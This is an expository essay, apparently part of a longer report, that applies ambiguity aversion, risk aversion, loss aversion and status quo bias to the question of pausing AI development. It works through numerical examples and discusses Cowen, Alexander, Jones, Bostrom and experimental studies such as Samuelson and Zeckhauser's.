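Experiments with French engineering students suggest that it also matters whether experts disagree. The students considered hypothetical losses of €1,000. Sometimes two experts agreed that the chance of the loss was between, say, 0% and 20%, and sometimes one expert said 0% and the other said 20%. Someone who took the midpoint would treat both cases as a 10% chance. When the experts agreed on a range, the students showed the usual insensitivity to likelihood and gave unlikely losses too much weight. They did this less when the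 experts disagreed, apparently because they gave extra weight to an expert who sounded certain.

If people react to AI experts in the same way, an expert who calls catastrophe impossible or inevitable will sway them more than the probability alone would justify. Disagreement could then push public opinion in either direction, depending on which side has the more confident speakers. None of these experiments concerned AI, and a loss of €1,000 is a poor proxy for the end of civilization.

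### From a range of odds to a choice

Disagreement among experts should affect a careful decision maker's choice only when reasonable estimates lie on both sides of the point where pausing and continuing are equally good. In the earlier example, with continuing worth 100 or 0 and a pause worth 60, that point is a 40% chance of catastrophe. If every reasonable estimate is below 40%, continuing is better whichever one is right, and if every one is above 40%, pausing is better.

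People can apply such a threshold without stating it. In a survey of national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to keep American leadership in AI. Someone in that position can object to racing ahead on the basis of their own best estimate, without being averse to ambiguity.

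Suppose now that the reasonable estimates run from 1% to 50%. Continuing is worth 99 at the low estimate and 50 at the high one. Under maxmin only the 50 counts, and since the pause is worth 60, the pause is the better choice.

Alpha-maxmin is harder to persuade. With a weight of *α* on the worst case, continuing is worth

*α* × 50 + (1 − *α*) × 99 = 99 − 49*α*.

The value of continuing falls below 60 only when *α* is above 39/49, or about 0.8, which is a strong aversion to ambiguity. An *α* of 0.6 was enough to reproduce people's usual choices between bags of chips when they stood to gain. At 0.6, continuing is still worth about 70, so an ordinary dislike of ambiguity would not justify a pause in this example.

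A different range changes the answer more than a modest change of attitude does:

| Reasonable chances of catastrophe | Value of continuing | Weight on the worst case at which the pause wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% to 15.8% (middle 90% of AI models) | 84.2 to 96.5 | None |
| 1% to 50% (the example) | 50 to 99 | Above 0.80 |
| 0% to 70% (middle 90% of researchers in 2023) | 30 to 100 | Above 0.57 |
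| 0% to 100% (all researchers in 2023) | 0 to 100 | Above 0.40 |

In the last row, a maxmin planner has to act as though catastrophe were certain, because at least one researcher said it was. Few people would want a government to make decisions that way. The planner could leave out the extreme answers, but would then have to judge which experts are worth listening to, and the argument from ambiguity was attractive because it seemed to avoid that dispute.

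In the smooth model, the planner can keep the extreme estimates but give them little weight. Suppose she finds only 1% and 50% reasonable and weights them equally. The ordinary expected utility of continuing is then 74.5, the average of 99 and 50. If *φ* is the logarithm, a mild form of ambiguity aversion, continuing is as good to her as a sure 70, and she continues. She needs a much more sharply curved function, such as *φ*(*x*) = −*x*^(−4), to lower the value of continuing to about 58.5, just below the pause. If she gives the 50% estimate a weight of only one fifth, the value is about 71 even with that function.

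All these results depend on giving the present a utility of 60. With the equal weights above, a person who rates the present at 80 prefers the pause even without ambiguity aversion, since 80 is more than 74.5. Ambiguity aversion matters most when the choice is already close.

### The unknown odds of a pause

The calculations so far treat the odds of each outcome of a pause as known, like the odds of drawing the red ball. A critic can fairly object that these odds are also unknown, since nobody has tried a pause on this scale.

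The outcome of a pause is ambiguous mainly because of rivals. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that both countries and companies are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. What happens to a country that pauses depends on whether others do too, and it cannot use past frequencies to estimate how likely that is. Conitzer accordingly treats the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice.

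An international agreement would help, but people disagree about how likely it is to be reached and to hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that halting the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. One expert thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Even a signed agreement could fail if a government or company trained a model in secret.

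Critics also worry that AI would advance too quickly after a pause. If the pause limits only the training of large models, researchers can keep improving their methods and manufacturers can keep making chips. When the pause ends, developers could make several years' progress in a few months, leaving less time to notice problems than if they had never stopped.

To add these doubts to the example, suppose that a pause may fail and end in catastrophe, worth 0, and that any chance of failure between 0% and 40% is reasonable. The pause is then worth between 36 and 60. Continuing is worth 50 at worst, so maxmin now recommends continuing. Alpha-maxmin does too, whatever the weight, because continuing is also better in the best case. Maxmin favours continuing whenever the highest reasonable chance of failure is above one in six.

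This reversal is less damaging than it looks, because it assumes that a failed pause always ends in catastrophe. More often, perhaps, a pause would fail because developers went back to training, which would leave the world roughly where it would have been anyway. If a failed pause is exactly as good as continuing, its value in the worst case is

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56,

and maxmin still prefers the pause. With a 40% chance of failure, a failed pause would have to be worth less than 35 to reverse that. So it is not enough for a critic to show that a pause might fail. The critic also has to show that a failed pause could be much worse than no pause.

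That could well be true of some pauses. If only the most careful company stopped, a less careful one might take the lead, and a sudden rush of progress afterwards could be more dangerous than steady growth. The claim is harder to believe about a pause that covered research and included all the leading developers. The AI Futures Project's plan is designed to address some of these problems. According to Axios, it would slow the research itself, force laboratories to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

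Irving doubts that rivals are as good an excuse as the companies suggest. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he told Reuters in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, and he accused the companies of exaggerating how far the problem is purely one of coordination. This is a fair reply to a company that could slow down without losing its lead, but it doesn't help estimate the odds that the others would follow.

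Under a pause, people would go on dying of cancer and heart disease at rates that doctors know quite well. Critics sometimes add lost medical progress to the list of unknowns, since nobody can say which cures a pause would delay. That loss is real, but it does not make a pause ambiguous in the same way, because the unknown is how many of these deaths AI would prevent, which is uncertainty about the benefits of continuing. The example already counts those benefits in the 100, so subtracting them from the 60 as well would count them twice.

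A pause would also leave other dangers in place. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total danger this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. In the slow scenario, most of the danger therefore came from other causes, such as wars and pandemics. The odds of these are uncertain too, although people can learn from past wars and epidemics.

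The institute's forecasts give some support to slowing down, since the median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times more likely with rapid progress than with slow progress. However, the comparison does not estimate the effect of a pause, because progress could also be slow because the technical problems were hard, and then there would be no rivals waiting for a ban to end. The odds under a pause are probably better known than the odds under continued development if the pause is broad and verifiable, but this is doubtful if only one company or country pauses.

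### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen drew the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody had much idea what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to when they were new, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means regarding every specific scenario, including extinction, as rather unlikely. He thinks people who reason at length about AI drift towards pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than the complicated ways a society might adapt. He supports AI safety work and has funded some, but concludes that "we should take the plunge".

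Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they would not find that reassuring.

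Alexander then considers what Cowen might have meant. Cowen may have meant that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the burden of proof lies with the pessimists. But one could equally say that more intelligent successor species have tended to wipe out their predecessors, and there is no neutral way to choose between the two comparisons. Or he may have meant that extinction is one of a hundred possible futures and so has a chance of about 1%. That would work only if the hundred futures were equally likely, and anyone can lengthen the list indefinitely by splitting the harmless futures into more specific ones. A lack of proof that AI will kill everyone doesn't justify putting the chance at zero either.

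These objections succeed against the claim that ignorance makes catastrophe unlikely. Alexander's own rule, that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, is weaker because the answer again depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who distinguishes catastrophe, a good future and a disappointing one, and knows nothing about any of them, could just as well give each a probability of one third. Alexander does not derive his own 33% for extinction from this rule, and describes it as the result of long thought. A set of priors represents total ignorance more faithfully, since it does not require a precise probability.

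Cowen's better argument, which Alexander does not address, is that people will face radical uncertainty anyway, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending with or without AI. If so, it makes no sense to compare an uncertain future with a stable present, as people do when they ask whether you would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. The question becomes whether "we at least get something for our trouble".

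This amounts to denying that a pause has better-known odds, and it changes the models' results. Suppose people know nothing about either option, so that the chance of disaster could be anything from 0% to 100% whether they pause or continue. Both options are then worth 0 at worst, so maxmin cannot choose between them. Under alpha-maxmin, continuing is worth (1 − *α*) × 100 and a pause (1 − *α*) × 60. Anyone who gives the best case any weight therefore prefers to continue, because the best case is worth more under continuing than under a pause.

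But we are probably not equally ignorant about pausing and continuing. Slower AI development does not expose people to everything that superintelligence might do, even if wars and other technologies make the coming decades turbulent. Cowen is also less agnostic than he says. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, that AI could prolong American leadership, and that no international agreement is possible. Someone who trusts those forecasts has no good reason to dismiss every forecast of catastrophe on the grounds that the future is unpredictable.

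### Risk aversion without ambiguity

Someone who treats the odds as known exactly can also favour a pause, or decades of continuing. The economist Charles Jones shows this in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where the choice depends on risk aversion. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good, which ends both the growth and the danger.

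Running the AI for one more year makes everyone 10% richer in all later years but carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. This is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in a year. Jones assumes they start at about six times. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so the ratio eventually reaches ten and they stop running the AI.

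How soon they stop depends on how quickly the utility of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which also determines their risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* years of consumption. They stop when this reaches ten, after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer and the chance that AI has killed everyone is about 33%. If people are somewhat more risk-averse, so that each doubling adds only half as much utility as the one before, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption. They then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the chance that AI has killed everyone is about 4%.

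A change in risk aversion that economists would consider modest thus shortens the use of AI from 40 years to less than five. But Jones found that people will accept much more danger if AI also improves medicine enough to make them live much longer, because they are then risking lives to extend lives rather than to gain consumption they hardly need.

Ambiguity aversion would enter this model through the 1% annual danger, which Jones treats as known. Suppose the planner thinks that any annual danger between 0.1% and 2% is reasonable. Under maxmin she acts as though it were 2%. Running the AI is then worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so she never switches the AI on. This holds even with logarithmic utility, under which Jones's planner would have run the AI for 40 years. Ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion,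 since both sound like caution, but better estimates of the danger can remove the ambiguity, while a risk-averse person may still refuse the gamble when she knows the odds exactly.

### Ambiguity aversion in climate models

Climate economists have worked out what ambiguity aversion implies for a real decision more fully than anyone in AI policy has. They too face experts who give conflicting probabilities, because scientists disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. In *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2013), Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal added that disagreement to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, and used the smooth model to evaluate policies. They found that greater ambiguity aversion made cutting emissions more valuable, and in some plausible cases much more valuable.

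*Ambiguous Tipping Points* (2016), by Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, reports a smaller effect for climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which the climate system changes abruptly. Nobody knows where these thresholds are, which makes them a closer parallel to an AI catastrophe than gradual warming is. In the paper's model, aversion to this ambiguity raised the optimal carbon tax only slightly.

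Ambiguity aversion favours cutting emissions in these models because the cuts do the most good if the pessimistic scientists are right. They cost something in every case, but they prevent far more damage in a world that warms quickly than in one that warms slowly. A temporary pause could work in the same way. Suppose it halves the chance of catastrophe, whatever that chance is, and costs 15 in delayed benefits:

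| Chance of catastrophe if developers continue | Value of continuing | Value of pausing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 84.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| Average, with equal weights | 74.5 | 72.25 |
| Smooth model, logarithmic *φ* | 70.4 | 71.2 |

Continuing is slightly better on plain expected utility, but the pause is better under the mild, logarithmic form of ambiguity aversion. This version of the argument requires the pause to help most in the world where AI is most dangerous. It doesn't require the odds under a pause to be known, since the chance of catastrophe after a pause could be anything from 0.5% to 25%.

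Supporters of a pause can reasonably expect it to help most if AI is hard to control, because extra time for safety work is worth little if AI was going to be safe anyway. But if a pause handed the lead to reckless developers, it would do the most harm in that same case, and ambiguity aversion would then count against it. The comparison with climate policy is weakest here, because cutting one country's emissions reduces warming to some extent even if its neighbours carry on as before, whereas if one company doesn't train a model, another may simply train it first.

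## Loss aversion and the choice of reference point

The calculations so far gave each outcome a fixed utility, such as 60 for the present, but people often judge an outcome by comparing it with another one. A salary of $50,000 is good news for someone who earned $40,000 last year and bad news for someone who earned $60,000. The outcome they compare with is their reference point, and they count anything better as a gain and anything worse as a loss. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse person may therefore feel differently about a pause depending on whether it seems to protect what people have or to take away what AI could give them.

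### The value function

Reference points are central to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose rather than how they should. In an experiment from their paper *Prospect Theory* (1979), 70 people imagined that they had received 1,000 in cash. They chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000, and 84% took the certain 500. Another 68 people imagined that they had received 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% of them took the gamble.

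In both groups, the safe option left a person with 1,500, and the gamble left them with either 1,000 or 2,000. Someone who cared only about the final amount would make the same choice in either group. The participants seem to have ignored the initial gift and thought only about what they could gain or lose from there.

Prospect theory represents this with a value function, which assigns a value to each gain or loss and is zero at the reference point. The function flattens as gains or losses grow, so the difference between gaining 100 and gaining 200 feels larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and gaining 1,200. This makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid a certain loss, which explains the answers above. Kahneman and Tversky allowed that people may not gamble this way when the larger loss is intolerable, and human extinction would presumably qualify.

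The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, thought this asymmetry far too extreme for income effects or ordinary risk aversion to explain. If we ignore the flattening, the value of a change *x* is

*v*(*x*) = *x* for a gain, and *v*(*x*) = *λ* × *x* for a loss,

where *x* is negative for a loss and *λ* is the loss aversion coefficient. At *λ* = 1, gains and losses count equally. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate was 2.25. Someone with that coefficient would refuse a coin toss that could lose them $100 unless they stood to win more than $225.

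### How strong is loss aversion?

The famous estimate of 2.25 came from only 25 graduate students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean coefficient was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Few features of the studies were strongly related to the size of the estimates.

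Two earlier reviews found weaker loss aversion, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One covered 17 studies of financial lotteries and estimated a coefficient of 1.31. The other covered 33 studies of how consumers choose brands and estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model.

The basic patterns of prospect theory have held up well. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put questions from the 1979 paper to about 4,000 people in 19 countries and replicated most of the original results, though the effects were often weaker. But nearly all of those questions offered either gains alone or losses alone, so the replication provides little evidence about how heavily people weigh losses against gains.

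Critics doubt that loss aversion is a general feature of human psychology. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that losses sometimes weigh more than gains and sometimes the same or less, depending on the context. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart had shown in 2015 that the result depends on the range of amounts in an experiment. Experimenters often offer larger gains than losses, which makes a loss of a given size look large by comparison. When Walasek and Stewart offered larger losses than gains, gains weighed more than losses.

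Loss aversion also varies from person to person. In laboratory samples, roughly a quarter of participants weigh gains more heavily than losses, and Jonathan Chapman and colleagues reported in 2024 that such people are considerably more common in the general population than among students. An average loss-aversion coefficient near 2 is therefore a reasonable summary of the experiments but a poor guide to any one person. It is an even worse guide to how people would weigh a catastrophe, because the experiments mostly used small or imaginary sums of money.

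### The same choice from two reference points

The earlier example shows how much the reference point can matter. Continuing is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, while a pause is worth 60. At a 30% chance of catastrophe, continuing has an expected utility of 70, compared with 60 for a pause. The calculations below use a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 and leave out every other distortion described by prospect theory, including people's tendency to exaggerate small probabilities.

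Take first a person whose reference point is the present. For her the pause changes nothing, so it scores 0. Continuing offers a 70% chance of gaining 40 and a 30% chance of losing 60:

0.7 × 40 − 2.25 × 0.3 × 60 = 28 − 40.5 = −12.5.

She prefers the pause. Another person already thinks of the good future as his and measures everything from 100. For him the pause is a certain loss of 40, which scores −2.25 × 40 = −90. Continuing brings a 30% chance of losing 100:

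−2.25 × 0.3 × 100 = −67.5.

He prefers to continue. The two people agree about the probabilities and how good each outcome is, and they are equally loss-averse. They disagree only because they measure gains and losses from different reference points.

The first result requires fairly strong loss aversion. With the present as the reference point, continuing scores 28 − 18*λ*, which is negative only if *λ* is above 28/18, or about 1.56. Published estimates of *λ* fall on both sides of that value.

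| Source of the estimate | Coefficient | Score of continuing, from the present | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | −12.5 | Pause |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | −7.2 | Pause |
| Brand choices, higher estimate | 1.73 | −3.1 | Pause |
| Brand choices, lower estimate | 1.49 | +1.2 | Continue |
| Financial lotteries | 1.31 | +4.4 | Continue |

The result also depends on the chance of catastrophe. With the present as the reference point, a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 lowers the threshold at which pausing becomes better from a 40% chance to about 23%. Loss aversion changes the choice only for someone whose estimate lies between those two figures. A loss-averse person who put the chance at 10% would still continue. If she rated the present at 80 instead of 60, though, loss aversion would lower the threshold from 20% to 10%, so it could change the choice at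 probabilities that many AI researchers find reasonable.

Loss aversion has no effect on the second person's choice, although it can seem to push him towards continuing. He sees only losses in both options, so the coefficient multiplies both scores by the same amount, and he continues whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 40%, as expected utility recommends. Moving the reference point up to the promised future removes the extra protection that loss aversion gave the present.

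The flattening of the value function can push him further, because it makes people more willing to gamble when every option looks like a loss. With the curvature that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, he would accept up to about a 45% chance of catastrophe.

A person can prefer continuing without counting on the whole improvement from 60 to 100, and few people fully count on a future they have only heard about. With a 30% chance of catastrophe and a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25, she prefers the pause only if her reference point is below about 74, so she would rather continue once she counts on a little more than a third of the improvement.

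### Expectations as reference points

Kahneman and Tversky thought that the reference point is usually what a person has now, but that expectations and the wording of a question can move it. In 2006 the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin built a theory in which the reference point is what the person recently expected. An employee who expected a large raise and gets a small one feels a loss, even though she earns more than before.

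In their theory a person cares about an outcome itself and about how it compares with what she expected. If she expected a gamble, she compares the outcome with each of the gamble's possible results, weighted by its probability. Suppose the outcome and the comparison count equally, the coefficient is 2.25 and the chance of catastrophe is again 30%.

Someone who expects a pause takes its value, 60, as her reference point. The pause is still worth 60 to her because it brings no gain or loss relative to that point. Continuing is worth 57.5, which is its expected utility of 70 minus the 12.5 from the first calculation, so she prefers the pause.

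Someone who expects development to continue has a 70% expectation of 100 and a 30% expectation of 0. For him a pause is a loss of 40 compared with the good future and a gain of 60 compared with the catastrophe:

60 − 0.7 × 2.25 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 60 − 63 + 18 = 15.

Continuing can disappoint him too, if he hopes for the good future and gets the catastrophe, or pleasantly surprise him if the reverse happens. Each combination has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21:

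70 + 0.21 × 100 − 0.21 × 2.25 × 100 = 70 + 21 − 47.25 = 43.75.

| What the person expects | Value of a pause | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| A pause | 60 | 57.5 |
| Continuing | 15 | 43.75 |

Each person prefers what they already expected, and Kőszegi and Rabin call such a self-supporting plan a personal equilibrium. If the public reacts this way, a pause would be harder to introduce after years of promised cures than before anyone had heard of them. Amodei's forecast of rapid cures may make a pause feel like a loss to a patient who believes it. By the same reasoning, an announced and widely expected pause would meet less resistance than a sudden one.

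The evidence for this theory is mixed, and the experiments mostly concern effort at work and the exchange of everyday goods. Expectations about AI are also much vaguer than expectations about pay. People who weigh gains more heavily than losses should not react this way, which makes the effect harder to detect in a group that includes them.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known attempt to change what people compare a pause with. Opponents of rapid AI development sometimes liken it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player who refuses to pull the trigger goes on living. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that developing superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it. He also responds to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds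 It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would make the average remaining life about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

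(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average remaining life, launching would increase life expectancy only when the chance of failure was below one third.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting reduces the danger of the launch, but some people die in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

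(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the current annual death rate of 1/40, *m*₁ is the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If safety work achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the formula gives the same 97% as before. If it cuts the danger by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should wait until the danger is down to about 19%. Starting from a 50% danger, that takes 9.4 years.

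Further versions add a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after the launch, and risk aversion about the length of life. The table shows the best delay when safety work cuts the danger by 10% a year. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 20% initial danger | 50% initial danger | 80% initial danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
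| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These results support continuing less strongly than the comparison with surgery suggests. On these assumptions, anyone who thinks an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone should want to wait many years. Bostrom also suggests moving quickly only until the technology is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because researchers could learn the most from studying the real system.

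He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, for instance, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. It could also become permanent if people postponed the launch each time the date arrived.

### Objections to the timing model

The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive now. He acknowledges this and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The omission matters a great deal because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits.

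In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader reran the model and showed that even a modest concern for future people changes its recommendation from a short pause to a long one. With an initial danger of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay for people alive now is eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they gave up 10% of those years for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 more. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 6%, compared with nearly 19% after eight months.

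Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things living people want, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said he was working out the consequences of one moral view without endorsing it as the whole truth. He added that concern for others can favour speed as well as delay, since people want their parents as well as their children to live. That is a fair answer about living family members, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive.

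Another commenter built an uncomfortable case from one of Bostrom's footnotes. In the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk below which life expectancy rises, not an acceptable level of risk. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to advance.

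Critics also questioned the assumption that superintelligence is the main hope for much longer lives. Bostrom considers other medical advances and says that an expected 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline could justify waiting 50 years. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would greatly change the answer.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He also distrusts Bostrom's statement that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, because it lets Bostrom disown recommendations that readers will naturally take from his paper. Clark (2026), for example, headed a summary of Bostrom's paper in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives,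 so we should go for it", although the next line did mention slowing down at the very end.

### How much of the surgery argument is framing?

The comparison with surgery changes both the reference point and the payoffs. A heart patient who refuses an operation dies, while a Russian roulette player who refuses to play survives. On the scale of the earlier example, where extinction is worth 0 and a successful launch 100, a remaining life of 40 years is worth only about 3, rather than 60, if a successful launch would bring 1,400 years.

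Bostrom's formulas contain no reference point, so framing cannot have produced the 97%. Adding loss aversion shows how much difference it could make. Suppose a person regards her expected 40 years as hers and measures gains and losses from there, with a coefficient of 2.25. A successful launch is then a gain of 1,360 years and a failed one a loss of 40, which counts as 90. She accepts the launch if

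(1 − *x*) × 1,360 > *x* × 90,

which is true when *x* is below about 94%. Loss aversion has lowered the limit by only three percentage points, because the prize is so large. Someone who doubts the conclusion should therefore question the 1,400 years, or the decision to count only living people, before blaming the choice of reference point.

The reference point matters more if the benefits are modest. If a successful launch adds only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33% without loss aversion and about 18% with it. Describing the present as a fatal illness could nearly double the risk a loss-averse person would accept, even if she learned nothing new about the technology.

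Loss aversion could also explain a reaction that Bostrom attributes to risk aversion. He observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His model of moderate risk aversion explains this by giving later years less value than earlier ones. On that model, someone with 40 years left would accept the coin toss if winning added at least 62 years. Someone with a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 would want at least 90 more. Describing the same choice differently can change a loss-averse person's decision by moving her reference point, but it should not affect how much she values her later years.

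The surgery analogy misrepresents most people's situation as much as the roulette analogy does. A roulette player who walks away is safe, whereas everyone alive will eventually die. But Bostrom's patient has only months left, while the average person in his model has 40 years. The surgery analogy fits a dying 80-year-old much better than a healthy 20-year-old, and Bostrom accepts that the old and sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

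The surgery analogy fits humanity as a whole even less well. Every individual will die without some medical breakthrough, but humanity can survive them because people have children. A patient who chooses surgery also risks only her own life, while a failed AI launch would kill people who had opposed it.

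## Status quo bias, defaults and omission bias

Loss aversion is one reason people leave things as they are, since almost any change means giving something up. Psychologists distinguish status quo bias, the tendency to favour the current option beyond its merits, from two related effects. The default effect is the extra support an option gains because it is what happens if nobody makes a decision. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting.

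Status quo bias, default effects and omission bias are hard to tell apart in daily life. Someone who stays with her insurer keeps what she has, accepts the default and takes no action. But the three can favour different choices when things change without anyone acting. If a law will expire next year unless parliament renews it, the law is the status quo but its expiry is the default. A legislator who favours existing arrangements will want to renew it, while one who is afraid of doing harm by acting may let it lapse. A default can also exist without a status quo, as when a form for new employees arrives with one pension plan already ticked.

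### The 1988 experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, some students imagined they had inherited money from a great-uncle and chose between moderate-risk shares, high-risk shares, treasury securities and municipal bonds. Others read that the great-uncle had already invested much of the money in one of these, and that switching would cost next to nothing.

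Each student saw only one version of a question. Samuelson and Zeckhauser could therefore compare how often people chose an option when it was the status quo, when nothing was, and when another option was. These are some of the results for questions with four options:

| Option | Chosen as the status quo | Chosen with no status quo | Chosen against another status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of a road safety budget to car design | 52% | 18% | 16% |
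| A red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| An academic job on the East Coast | 65% | 52% | 29% |
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |

Only 23 to 46 students answered each neutral version, so any single result is unreliable. The full set of 66 comparisons is more convincing. In 46 of them, students chose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often when there was no status quo, and least often when another option was the status quo.

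Samuelson and Zeckhauser then fitted one rule to all the questions. If a share *N* of people choose an option when nothing is the status quo, the share choosing it is about

0.17 + 0.83 × *N* when it is the status quo, and 0.83 × *N* when another option is.

This pattern would appear if about one person in six chose the status quo whatever it was, and everyone else chose as though there were no status quo. With two equally popular options, the status quo gets 59% of choices and the alternative gets 41%. With four, the status quo gets about 38% and each alternative about 21%. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option that 10% of people would choose on its merits rises to 25%, while one that 90% would choose gains little because few people would otherwise reject it.

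The students also stayed close to the status quo when they could choose any amount. As water commissioners in a drought, they gave a town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the previous figure was 300,000. In another question, they said what change in rent would make them move a firm between an old building and a newer, more convenient one, with moving costs covered. Those starting in the new building wanted a 22% reduction to move to the old one, while those starting in the old building would pay only about 10% extra, on the same scale, to move to the new one.

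The evidence was weaker when students created the status quo themselves. They leased aircraft for an airline in two successive years and could change the fleet for free. In one version, 87% chose a large fleet when the forecast was good in the first year, but only 66% did so when it was good in the second year, after a bad first year. Two of the four versions showed no significant effect.

### Health plans and a replication

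Nobody paid the students or held them to their answers, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. Harvard offered its employees several new health plans in the 1980s. Of the employees who joined in 1985 or 1986, 6% to 25% chose the old Blue Cross plan, depending on their age, while 27% to 50% of those who had enrolled before 1980 still had it. Only about 3% of employees changed plans in a typical year.

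These figures do not separate bias from practical reasons for not switching, because many of the new plans would have meant changing doctors. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that let patients keep their doctors, 466 members moved to it within a year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that the familiar name and the simpler comparison helped, but the move also suggests that some people who had kept their old plans had a good reason to.

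Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with 311 and then 316 Americans recruited online. They found the bias again for the safety budget, the investments and the academic job, but little sign of it for the colour of a car. They also calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported, so some of the variation in its results was probably noise.

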